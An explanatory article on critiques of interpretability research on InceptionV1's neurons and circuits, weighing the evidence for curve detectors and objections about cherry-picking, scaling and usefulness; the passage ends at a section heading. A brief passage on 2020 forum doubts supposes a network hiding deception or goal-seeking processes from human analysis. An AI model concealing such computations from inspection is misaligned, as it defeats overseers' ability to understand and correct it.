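# Critiques of vision circuit analysis: selective examples, limits of hand analysis, and practical value

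## What did the vision circuits researchers do, and what are the objections?

Vision circuit analysis is an attempt to explain how an image-recognition network works by studying its individual neurons and the connections between them. A small group of researchers, mostly at the AI company OpenAI, developed it between 2018 and 2021 on a single network, InceptionV1. They published the results in the online journal Distill as a series called the Circuits thread. The series became a starting point for much of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Critics have objected that the group showed its best cases, that the method needs too much human labour to work on larger networks, and that engineers got nothing usable out of it.

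### The network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input (here, the pixel values of a photograph) into an output (here, a score for each possible label). The arithmetic is arranged in layers of neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the products. It passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This result is the neuron's activation, and researchers say the neuron "fires" when it is high. One neuron excites another if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

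An algorithm, not a programmer, sets the network's weights during training. It runs labelled images through the network, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many times. The trained network sorts pictures well, but nobody has written down how it does so.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that each neuron draws on a small window of the layer before and applies the same weights at every position in the image. In symbols, the activation at position p is

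max(0, b + Σ w(c, d) · x(c, p + d))

where x(c, p + d) is the activation of neuron c in the previous layer at an offset d from p, w(c, d) is the corresponding weight, b is a constant, and the sum runs over all the neurons c and all the offsets d in the window. Two neurons therefore share a small grid of weights and not a single number. For a window of five by five positions the grid holds 25 weights, and a person can look at it as a picture. A "neuron" in this literature means one such detector together with all its copies across the image.

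Google researchers built InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, for the 2014 ImageNet image-recognition challenge. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described a 22-layer network whose design allowed more depth and width without more computation. It won the classification task, which was to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 classes, about a hundred of them kinds of dog. *Optimal Approach for Image Recognition using Deep Convolutional Architecture* (2019) gives its top-5 error as around 6.67%, meaning that the right label was missing from the network's five best guesses for about one picture in fifteen. The network was small for its time, with 7 million parameters (the weights and constants learned in training), compared with 60 million for the earlier AlexNet and 138 million for VGG-19, according to *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018).

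### The Circuits thread

In 2018, Chris Olah began using InceptionV1's weights to work out what its neurons compute. Gabriel Goh extended the work and found the first pattern that recurred across circuits. Nick Cammarata then traced much larger circuits and studied the neurons that detect curves in detail, while Ludwig Schubert analysed another family of neurons. Olah presented the ideas in a keynote talk in 2019. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published the founding essay, *Zoom In*, on March 10, 2020. In it, they asked what picture of neural networks would emerge if researchers spent "thousands of hours" tracing every neuron and its connections.

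The Circuits thread's home page on Distill puts InceptionV1 at around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to tackle, and proposes to "simply go through the model, neuron by neuron". The editors asked for short papers on single circuits or small families of neurons, invited critical commentary from experts in adjacent fields, and told readers to treat the content as "early stage exploratory research".

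The page lists nine articles and credits nine people. One article sorts all 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into groups. Several others study a few neurons in depth. For example, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of neurons that fire where fine detail on one side meets smooth texture on the other, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reverse-engineers how the network detects curves. The rest cover symmetries in the weights, ways of displaying weights, and larger patterns in how neurons and weights are arranged.

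The group doing this work stayed small. In his conference slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) counted more than 300 members in the project's open chat channel but only about 20 active participants, and about ten researchers with their own circuits projects. He estimated that the group by then understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

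The group used two basic tools to find out what a neuron does. The simpler one is to run many images through the network and pick out those that make the neuron fire, called its dataset examples. These can mislead because a photograph contains many things at once. Olah's example is neuron 409 of layer 4b, whose dataset examples show dog heads. The neuron might detect dog heads, but the same photographs would also turn up if it detected only snouts while taking input from a large area of the picture, or if it detected a fur texture that occurs only on heads.

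Feature visualization creates an image that makes a neuron fire strongly. Software typically starts from random noise, calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the neuron's activation, makes those changes, and repeats. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so the method gives evidence about what causes the neuron to fire, whereas photographs show what correlates with its firing. For neuron 409, the image combined snout, eyes and fur in an overall arrangement, which favoured the dog-head reading. The group also used these images as names for neurons, much as a programmer prefers a descriptive variable name to a number.

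### Three claims and their hedges

Olah and colleagues organised the essay around three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that people can rigorously study and understand them. They defined a feature as a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of its neurons, although they often found that a single neuron was enough.

The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. One of the researchers' examples is a car-detecting neuron in a middle layer. Its strongest inputs come from window detectors towards the top of its field of view and wheel detectors towards the bottom, so its weights roughly describe a car. On this view, someone who knows what the neurons stand for can read the algorithm from the weights.

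The third claim, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Much of the programme's value depends on this claim. If it is true, a catalogue of InceptionV1's features would be something like a periodic table for vision networks in general. If it is mostly false, the authors wrote, researchers would have to focus on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

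"Zoom In" calls its three claims "deliberately speculative". It models them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology and the third was badly wrong, and the essay argues that a strong claim can be worth stating even if it may turn out to be wrong. On universality, it says that "the only evidence we can offer today is anecdotal". The researchers had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network), and some low-level features also in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, but they had made no systematic comparison. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the thread enthusiastically in his Alignment Newsletter, also rated universality the most speculative of the three claims. Even on features, the essay claims only that understandable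 neurons or directions are typical, and it concedes that polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are a major obstacle.

### Doubts in 2020

The dispute predates its best-known critics. Olah and colleagues reported that the research community was "divided" over whether meaningful neurons exist. Many colleagues took them almost for granted, while others were deeply skeptical and suspected that earlier reports of such neurons were mistakes. Olah listed four papers from 2017 to 2019 as a "skeptical literature", by Donnelly and Roegiest, Morcos and colleagues, Geirhos and colleagues, and Ilyas and colleagues. *Zoom In* summarizes this work as arguing that networks may rely mainly on texture, local structure or patterns that people cannot perceive, that interpretable features may matter less to the network than uninterpretable ones, and that a neuron that looks interpretable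 may be doing something else. The essay adds that the issue is difficult partly because people lack clear language to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that happens to correlate with the object.

More objections came within weeks. In March 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger posted an approving summary of *Zoom In* on the forum LessWrong, and readers questioned whether understanding the parts would add up to understanding the whole. One brought up Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Anyone can predict a single cell's next state, but there is no obvious way to tell whether it will be on a million steps later without simulating the grid. Another reader replied that the comparison fails because a trained network, unlike a random starting grid, reflects a world full of repeated structure.

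Another worry was that researchers might become very good at "telling stories" about 95% of the weights while the other 5% hid what matters most, such as deception or an internal process that pursues its own goals. One commenter suggested rebuilding the network from the understood part alone and measuring how much performance drops. A large drop would count against the method even as pure science. Another commenter thought that something as consequential as deception would stay hidden only if the network actively obscured it. The reply was that ordinary training already produces features people cannot make out, so an important computation might be hard to unravel even without concealment. Another reader doubted that networks divide into neat parts. In very deep residual networks, where each layer adds a small correction to a running result, the computation seemed to this reader more like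 a continuous "massaging" of the data than a decision tree that a person could follow.

### The objections

These were passing remarks in a forum thread. Sustained criticism came later, and its targets widened. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 300 works on the inner structures of neural networks, including circuits, in *Toward Transparent AI* and judged the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive". Stephen Casper of MIT, who co-wrote the survey, published a series of forum posts in 2023 on interpretability from an engineer's point of view. He called the circuits research valuable and foundational to his own thinking, but criticised *Zoom In* by name. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued against the whole bottom-up approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, and listed feature visualization first among its disappointments.

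Critics charge that the published neurons and circuits were favourable cases. A network with thousands of neurons contains a vast number of possible small circuits, so someone who searches enough of them will find a few that seem to make sense. Casper objected that *Zoom In* presents selected examples without correcting for the number of hypotheses the researchers could have tried. He also compared the clear images on the cover of the group's 2017 article on feature visualization with images he described as typical, from a deep layer of a later Inception network, and found the typical ones much less clear. Hendrycks and Hiscott likewise complain that visualizations are less clear when nobody has hand-picked them. Räuker and colleagues call cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" across interpretability, partly because it inflates the value of methods and steers the field towards ones that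 can explain only simple parts of a network. They want researchers to explain neurons and tasks chosen at random or by an adversary, and to say when a method succeeds only in some cases. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 survey, still warns of "cherry-picked" achievements.

Another objection is that analysis by hand cannot scale to large networks. According to Räuker and colleagues, many successes of circuit analysis involved toy models and took intensive effort from human experts, so practical methods will probably need automation. Casper added that researchers had chosen tasks with trivial solutions, where a person can easily guess the mechanism. People use neural networks for problems whose solutions they cannot write down, and for those problems guessing the mechanism is the hard part. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that any method could overcome the problem of scale, because an advanced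 model's weights fill terabytes and they think an explanation short enough for a person to grasp is unlikely to capture what the model does. The circuits researchers knew of the problem, and in 2020 Olah listed scaling the analysis to very large models among his open questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still counts poor scaling among the main limits of mechanistic analysis, but as an open challenge rather than a fundamental barrier.

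The last objection is that circuit analysis has had little practical use. Casper judges a method by whether it helps people find and fix faults in AI systems, and he wrote that by 2023 mechanistic work had failed to produce competitive tools that engineers could apply to real problems. He blamed this partly on evaluation by intuition and, like Räuker and colleagues, called for benchmarks to compare circuit analysis with rival methods on the same task. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, also from 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie says of feature visualization that "it's pretty but is this useful?" In 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott described the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent" and recommended that the field put fewer resources into the mechanistic approach.

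## How strong is the evidence for curve detectors, the best-studied case?

Ten neurons in layer 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, respond to curved lines and boundaries, each at a different orientation. The circuits researchers spent months studying them and chose them with skeptics in mind. Researchers widely agree that the first layer of a vision network contains edge detectors, but many doubt that later layers contain detectors for ears, cars or faces. Curve detectors fall in between. Artificial curves are easy to draw and vary in experiments, and the neurons are only a few layers deep, so a person can trace their weights back to the pixels. If the evidence for these neurons were weak, there would be little reason to trust claims about neurons that have been studied less.

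Olah and colleagues define a curve detector narrowly, as a neuron that responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, near one preferred orientation. It fires slightly more if short lines meet the curve at right angles, and it responds best when the two sides of the curve differ in colour. The definition excludes neurons that use curves to detect something larger, such as circles or spirals, and neurons that respond to straight lines or sharp corners.

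Saying that such a neuron "detects curves" involves four claims: that curves themselves cause it to fire, rather than something that tends to accompany them in photographs; that it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; that it has no other important function; and that the ten neurons together cover every orientation. The researchers listed these claims separately because they suspected that people who disagreed about what a neuron detects were often arguing about different claims.

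### Seven arguments

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments, four about what makes the neurons fire and three about their connections. Feature visualization produced curves every time, even after the group added a term that rewarded variety. The photographs that made the neurons fire most also contained curves at the expected orientation, and photographs with moderate activations contained less perfect or slightly rotated ones. When the group tested artificial curves, the neurons fired only near their preferred orientation, and they did not fire strongly at straight lines or sharp corners. The group also rotated photographs that excited one of the neurons. As the image turned, that neuron gradually stopped firing and its neighbour in the family started, as one would expect if they detect rotated versions of the same shape.

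Photographs, drawn stimuli and tuning curves (plots of a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus) are classic methods in visual neuroscience. The group adopted them partly in response to criticism. In the essay, the group thanks Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about not using tuning curves.

The remaining arguments come from the weights. The weights leading into a curve detector form a recognizable procedure for finding curves. Neurons that take input from curve detectors respond to things that contain curves, such as circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. Someone who understands the procedure can write weights from scratch that behave much like the originals.

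These methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement strengthens the evidence somewhat. Photographs show only correlation, and optimized images reach activations that real photographs may never produce. Drawn stimuli test only the shapes that someone thought of drawing. But the same few people applied all the methods and already expected to find curves. They concluded that curves cause these neurons to fire, that each neuron responds to a different orientation, and that any other trigger must be rare or weak, though they conceded that their arguments do not fully exclude a rare second trigger.

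Work on AlexNet offers some outside support. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested whether the network's units share the shape preferences of V4, a middle stage of the brain's visual system, using shapes from earlier studies of living V4 neurons. According to the journal reviewers' summary, an existing model of how V4 neurons respond to the curvature of an outline described some of the units well, and these units kept their preference when the shape moved. However, the best natural images excited the same units more than the simple shapes did, so a unit can pass a test for curvature and still respond more to something else.

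### One neuron across its whole range

The group concentrated on one neuron, 3b:379 (neuron 379 of layer 3b), because some of the tests took a lot of manual labour. Its weighted sum averages about −200 across the dataset, and the neuron fires only when the sum is positive, which happens in about 11% of cases. The positive values follow an exponential distribution, becoming rarer by a constant factor with each equal step up, so strong firing is very rare.

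The researchers sampled images at random from each level of activation. The highest activations came from curves like the one in the feature visualization, and weak activations came from curves that were too flat, badly angled or otherwise flawed. Images near zero mostly contained straight lines or no arc at all, and the most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The weighted sum therefore ranks images roughly by how well they match one particular curve, even among images that don't activate the neuron.

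A sorted set of photographs can still mislead. Many of the images that excite 3b:379 most show clocks, so it could be mistaken for a clock detector. To check this, the researchers used the terms of the weighted sum to calculate how much each neuron in the layer below contributed. They then produced images of the contributing features, which showed the curves in the photographs.

Nick Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He drew a fixed number of images from each band of activation and sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. His labels lined up well with the activations, but the neuron also fired on many images that he had not labelled as curves or even imperfect curves. The group examined the contributing inputs for these images and found subtle curves in many of them. After looking at hundreds of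 curves, Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. The group suggested that the neuron detects curves better than a person does in such cases.

That may be so, but the check is weaker than it looks, because the neuron's main inputs are earlier curve detectors with positive weights along an arc. A picture of these inputs will therefore tend to show an arc whenever the neuron fires, whether or not a person would see a curve in the photograph.

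Sampling evenly from each band also hides how rarely the neuron fires strongly. When the researchers weighted the labels by how often each activation occurs, the strong activations almost disappeared from the chart. In the weighted chart, the neuron fired weakly or not at all for most of the images labelled as curves. The researchers attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of clear curves.

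Engineers usually judge a detector by its precision (the share of its firings that are correct) and its recall (the share of real cases it catches). The group gave no precision-recall curve because labelling errors would dominate the recall figure. If the neuron does not fire on 89,000 of 100,000 image crops, and the labeller wrongly sees a curve in 2% of those, these errors alone add 1,780 apparent misses. That could easily exceed the number of clear curves in the sample.

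The researchers instead used a measure called contribution to expected value. They multiplied each activation level by its probability. The products add up to the neuron's average output, so each one shows how much of that average comes from its level. The table shows this calculation for an invented neuron.

| Activation | Share of cases | Activation × share | Share of average output |
|---|---|---|---|
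| 0 | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.9 | 31% |
| 200 | 1% | 2.0 | 69% |

This neuron fires weakly nine times as often as it fires strongly, but more than two-thirds of its total output comes from the strong firings. Measuring total output makes sense because later neurons receive each activation multiplied by a weight, so one activation of 200 adds as much to their sums as twenty activations of 10. The researchers thought this measure was conservative, because in some places the network passes on only the highest activation in a neighbourhood (max pooling), which makes strong activations matter even more.

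By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of 3b:379's output. This supports the claim but does not settle it, because the other 45% comes from images that Cammarata put in neither group. The researchers attributed this remainder to labelling errors and noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They may well be right, but a neuron with a diffuse second function could produce the same figure. The labels also came from a single person, an author of the work.

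Clear curves are rare in photographs, so the group drew its own and varied their orientation and curvature. The most effective drawings had about the same orientation and curvature as the feature visualization, and they drove activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Colour and brightness made little difference. The neurons tolerated a wide range of radii and responded partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations, which raised the suspicion that they respond to any shape with the right orientation.

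To test this suspicion, the researchers drew angles. The neuron responded when either arm ran along its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle most closely matched the curve. They then rounded the corners step by step until the angles became arcs, and the strongest response rose with each step. That gradual rise is hard to explain if the neuron responds only to oriented edges.

The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The researchers had varied only those two properties, and they expected the neuron to be even more fragile if someone could alter every pixel. They found the same fragility in other neuron families, as early as the edge detectors in the second layer. "Curve detector" therefore describes how 3b:379 usually behaves, but not necessarily how it responds to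 images designed to fool it.

The ten neurons do not cover the circle evenly either. The researchers reported two large gaps at one end of the range and smaller ones at the other. Neurons that respond to curves in two orientations fill part of these gaps. Researchers later found more curve detectors there using sparse autoencoders, a method for finding features spread over several neurons.

### Why the strongest examples are not enough

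In the next layer, neuron 4a:406 looks like an upward-facing curve detector with confusing responses at two other angles. Using photographs, the researchers found that it fires at the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. They cited it as a case where interpretation becomes subjective, because a person has to decide whether to call the feature an abstract shape or part of an object.

An experiment on BERT, Google's language model, showed how much a neuron's strongest examples can mislead researchers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and read the ten from each collection that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221 in the final layer, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences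 described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. A researcher with only one of these collections could have reached a confident conclusion about the neuron, but that conclusion would have depended on the collection.

The team then repeated the exercise with 25 neurons chosen at random. Two people read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random draws. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The team also tested random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons, and both readers found patterns in 82% of those sets. A clear pattern among a neuron's top examples was therefore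 no evidence that the neuron was a meaningful unit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction belong to a cluster with something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so this cluster differs between datasets. They advised researchers to test interpretations on several datasets.

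They also looked beyond the top ten, at whether a given word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, but the figure fell to 7.4% for pairs that showed it in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages used for question answering. Even a pattern that holds across a neuron's whole activation range may therefore be specific to one kind of data.

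The BERT result gives good reason to doubt interpretations of any neuron that researchers know only from a feature visualization and its top photographs. The evidence for 3b:379 is less vulnerable to this problem because Cammarata's labels cover the whole range of activation, and the drawn curves serve as a second dataset without the biases of ImageNet photographs. But none of the seven arguments includes a comparison with random directions, so they do not show how interpretable an arbitrary mixture of layer 3b's neurons would have looked under the same methods.

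### How the network assembles a curve

The wiring is a different kind of evidence because it concerns how the neuron computes its response, not just which images excite it. In InceptionV1, edge detectors in the earliest layers feed into neurons for rough lines, which feed into neurons for clearer lines and small early curves. The curve detectors in 3b take their input mainly from these lines and early curves.

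In the example that Olah and colleagues describe in most detail, a five-by-five grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a full curve detector of the same orientation. The positive weights form an arc, surrounded by weights that are slightly negative or zero, so the full detector activates more strongly when the early one detects a small piece of curve anywhere along the arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the full detector along the same arc.

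In an invented example, five positions along the arc each have a weight of 2, the early detector has an activation of 3 at each position the arc covers, and the neuron's constant is −20. A complete arc adds 5 × 2 × 3 = 30, so the neuron fires at 10. An arc that covers only three of the positions adds 18, so the sum is −2 and the neuron does not fire. Curves of the opposite orientation would lower the sum further.

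If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the early detector fits better. The whole pattern of weights rotates from one curve detector to the next in the family. This regularity is good evidence for the explanation. Someone searching thousands of weights might find one grid that happens to look like an arc, but chance is unlikely to produce a family of grids that rotate in step with the neurons' preferred orientations.

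The account leaves out two things. One is what the essay calls a "long tail of smaller connections" to other features, many of which the researchers did not understand. Small connections can add up. A hundred connections, each a fiftieth as strong as the main one, together outweigh it when they all push in the same direction. The researchers saw no sign of a second cause of firing in the weights, but they could hardly rule one out when they did not know what many of the small weights did.

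The account also leaves out a step in the calculation. Many of these connections pass through a narrow intermediate layer, which mixes the incoming activations into a smaller number of values. The network sets any negative values to zero before applying the five-by-five weights. For their diagrams, the researchers skipped this step and multiplied the two sets of weights together. If an intermediate value is 3 − 5 = −2 and its next weight is 1, the diagram implies a contribution of −2, but the network passes on 0. The simplification is accurate unless intermediate values fall below zero, and misleading if they often do.

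### A curve detector written by hand

Cammarata and colleagues tested their understanding of the circuit by using its core ideas to build a curve-detecting network from scratch, without training it. In his 2020 slides, Olah described it as a reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers, with a small Python program filling in the weights. Rohin Shah, in his review of the thread, put its size at around 50,000 parameters and considered it strong evidence that at least the person who wrote it understood the curve detectors.

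The researchers compared the copy with the original by showing drawn curves of various radii and orientations to both, and reported that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones". But Shah noted that the hand-written version does not handle colours and textures as InceptionV1 does. *Image Model Interpretability*, a list of research problems, includes the questions of how well a person can hand-code curve detectors, whether the code could include colour, and how much performance it would recover.

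The copy shows that the procedure the researchers described is enough to detect curves. A vague or mistaken description would probably not have produced a working network. But the copy does not show that InceptionV1 uses only that procedure, since two different circuits can respond similarly to the same drawings. InceptionV1 must do something more to handle colour and texture, and part of that may lie in the small weights that the account leaves out.

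### Removing a dog-head detector

Researchers can also test an explanation of a circuit by changing the network's weights. Olah and colleagues argued that circuits are falsifiable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of such a change. They described a larger circuit suited to this test, which spans four layers and detects dog heads. Over three of these layers, the network has mirrored pathways for heads facing left and right, and each pathway inhibits the other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. One pair of neurons in the circuit responds to a head together with a neck, and the weights allow the head to count only on the correct side.

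The explanation implies that damaging the pathway for one direction should mainly affect how the network classifies animals facing that direction. Olah reported such a test in 2020. When the group removed the right-facing head-and-neck detector, the network misclassified animals facing right.

This is direct evidence that the detector matters to the network's output, and the error is in the direction the explanation predicts. But the brief report omits how many right-facing animals the network got wrong, how it did on left-facing animals, and what happened when a different neuron in the same layer was removed. Removing almost any useful neuron may cause some errors, so these comparisons are needed to determine how specific the effect is. The essay also mentions that parts of a head influence the later detectors through more direct routes that bypass the left and right pathways. The edit supports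 the claim that one of the pathways matters, but it does not show that the described circuit is the main route to the later detectors.

### Casper's objection and the random network

Casper accepted the curve circuit as a "great hypothesis", but he objected that picking out neurons and weights that seem to fit together and building a story about them does not test whether the story is true. He noted that explanations reached this way have failed to generalize before, citing the BERT illusion as one example.

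He supported the objection with an experiment on untrained networks. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, started with random weights and never changed them. Training instead adjusted a score for each weight, and the network used only the weights with scores in the top k% of their layer. A connection's score rose if its output tended to push the next neuron in the direction that reduced the error, and a connection that had dropped out could return. In a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and matched its accuracy on ImageNet.

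They attribute this to the enormous number of subnetworks in a large network. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of performing well, the chance that none of S subnetworks does is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. If q is one in a million and S is ten million, that chance is about 1 in 22,000.

Casper concluded that it is easy to find a circuit that performs some task inside a network. The search may only compress the network while keeping whatever helps with the task. When a reader asked why such a subnetwork should not generalize, he agreed that it might, but said that a subnetwork that does something in isolation does not necessarily do it as part of the whole network.

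Ramanujan and colleagues let an algorithm search a random network for a subnetwork that scored well on labelled images. The circuits researchers began with neurons whose behaviour they had already measured in the intact, trained network, then looked at the largest weights leading into them. The existence of useful subnetworks in random networks therefore doesn't undermine the finding that 3b:379 responds to curves at one orientation. It is a stronger objection to the explanation of the wiring, because leaving out the small weights is a form of pruning, and a pruned circuit that makes sense may not account for what the full circuit does.

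Even Casper conceded that the curve work was thorough enough to leave little room for plausible doubt about how that part of the network operates. Shah was often convinced by the first three kinds of evidence before he reached three more. Casper's remaining complaint about this example was that detecting curves is a very simple task, which concerns the example's importance more than its truth.

*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022), which proposes a computational method for extracting circuits, calls the Distill work a promising template and credits its diagrams with giving "strong visual intuition" for how simple features combine into complex ones. Visual intuition is a fair description of what the diagrams provide on their own. For the curve detectors, the rotating weights and the hand-written copy are stronger evidence, but neither quantifies how much of the neuron's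 behaviour the explanation covers.

### Putting a number on an explanation

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a way to calculate such a figure. They wrote that little work had been done on how well an interpretation explains the behaviour in question. According to Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, an explanation of a network can be read as a claim about which activations one could replace without affecting the network's behaviour. The method makes those replacements and checks whether the behaviour changes.

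The researcher first writes down an explanation of which parts of the network matter and what information each part carries. If a part is supposed to be irrelevant, the test replaces its activation with its activation on a different, randomly chosen input. If a part is supposed to carry only certain information, the replacement comes from another input that shares that information. The network then runs with all the replacements in place. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

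A common score is the percentage of loss recovered, where loss measures the network's error. Suppose the intact network has a loss of 1.0, a chance-level baseline has a loss of 3.0, and the network has a loss of 1.4 after the replacements. The explanation then recovers 1.6 of the 2.0 points between the baseline and the intact network, or 80%.

The method would directly address the gaps in the published account of 3b:379. A researcher would replace the inputs in the long tail with activations from random photographs, and give the early curve detectors activations from other photographs with the same curve in the same place. If the neuron's output hardly changed, the small weights would matter little, but a large change would mean the account was missing something important. Redwood Research demonstrated the method on other problems: how a small language model continues a sequence it has seen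 earlier in the text, and how another model decides whether brackets balance.

A low score does not always mean that the explanation is wrong, since the score also drops when the explanation fails to account for noise that may not matter to anyone. A high score has limits too, because the method only tests explanations that people supply and, as Casper observed, can only be as good as those hypotheses. He also warned against just searching for everything that can be scrubbed away without harm, because that would be network compression again, with the same risk of finding a subnetwork that works for no meaningful reason.

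Other tests restore one part of a damaged run and measure how much of the normal behaviour returns. *Structural Causal Models*, a page of documentation for circuit-testing software, gives the formula as

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. The clean run uses the normal input, the corrupted run uses an altered input, and the patched run uses the altered input but restores one part's activation from the clean run. If the preference is 4 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run, the part scores 0.75.

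A high score identifies a part that matters causally, but according to the documentation, the score depends on how the experimenter interferes with the network and which inputs they use. A high score also does not show that the part is sufficient or that no other set of parts would do as well. Without a comparison against randomly chosen parts, it does not show that the effect is specific to that part. The same questions apply to the dog-head edit.

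*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a mathematical theory for a stricter standard, under which an explanation is an understandable algorithm that faithfully simplifies the network. Roughly, changing one step of the algorithm should have the same effect as making the corresponding change to the network. A researcher could test the hand-written curve detector this way by silencing one of its early curve neurons and the matching neuron in InceptionV1, then checking whether both curve detectors lose the same part of their response. Agreement under many such changes would be much stronger evidence than agreement on drawn curves, because two circuits that reach the same output in different ways should respond differently when someone changes their intermediate steps.

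*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* takes a related approach to measuring vision circuits, isolating the connections in AlexNet that matter for recognizing particular categories. The procedure scores each connection by its estimated contribution to a category's output, removes the lowest-scoring ones, and tests the remaining circuit on new images. The circuits for different categories shared anywhere from less than 1% to more than 99% of their connections. The test on new images addresses part of Casper's worry about generalization, but even when a circuit passes, someone still has to work out what its connections compute, which is the task the curve researchers started with.

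## Were the documented neurons an interpretable minority?

The case for the curve detectors covers ten of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons, and critics doubt that the rest are as easy to understand. They allege cherry-picking in the published pictures, the choice of neurons and the search for circuits, and each allegation requires different evidence.

### The pictures

Casper, who often worked with feature visualizations, compared the 2017 cover with murkier images from OpenAI Microscope, a public website of neuron visualizations from several networks. He objected to papers that build their argument from a series of chosen examples without testing how common such examples are. He had no objection to an attractive cover, and admitted that he also opens his papers with his best examples.

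However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. The Microscope images came from a deep layer of a different network, Inception-v4, and depth alone makes a large difference. The appendix to the 2017 article *Feature Visualization* shows every unit in layers 3a to 5b of InceptionV1 and comments on each layer. It recommends layer 4c as the most rewarding place to start, and notes that some neurons in 4d react to several unrelated concepts and that images in 5a are harder to interpret. It describes the images in 5b, the deepest of these layers, as "mostly nonsensical collages" and says the neurons there no longer match particularly meaningful ideas.

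Casper was therefore right that the cover is unrepresentative, especially of deep layers, and it could mislead a reader who went no further. But the group had also published the unclear images, and described them frankly, six years before he wrote.

### Every neuron in five layers

The best reply to the complaint that the documented neurons were an interpretable minority is the group's survey of early vision, which lists unclear neurons along with clear ones and groups them into families such as edge, line and colour-contrast detectors. The survey also matters for judging the neurons that later got their own articles, because at least one family of them was found through systematic study. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, the group came across that family unexpectedly while going through the early layers systematically. It has fifteen members in layer 3a, about 6% of the layer.

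The survey is much weaker evidence about each neuron than the work on curves, though. It grew out of Olah's project of spending at least a little time on every neuron. Some neurons got whole articles, but many got only a few minutes of attention. The researchers described the families as ad hoc. They suspected that some were real groupings, but said that many others were categories of convenience or ones in which they had little confidence. Readers may also learn little from a label such as "texture" about how one neuron differs from the next.

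Some neurons did not fit well into any family. Layer 3b was especially frustrating because many of its neurons cannot be described simply in terms of lines or colours but are not yet specific to an object. Some seem to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things.

The survey also covers only the early layers, about a tenth of the network, which the researchers chose partly because they were easy to study. These layers are close to the pixels, have fewer neurons and can be explained with shorter circuits. Success there is therefore a poor guide to whether the other nine-tenths can be interpreted.

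Olah estimated in 2020 that coverage was about 80% in early vision and that about 3,000 neurons were well understood overall. If "early vision" means the 1,056 neurons in the survey, about 845 of the 3,000 were among them. The other 2,150 or so would make up roughly 24% of the remaining 8,950 neurons, compared with 80% in early vision.

By the group's own estimate, it understood most neurons in the early layers but a minority in the network as a whole. *Curve Detectors* concedes as much in general terms: "we know not every neuron is meaningful". The 24% figure means that the published examples could not establish that most later neurons are interpretable. It is not an estimate of how many are, because a neuron that nobody has understood yet may still be understandable.

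### Searching through the weights

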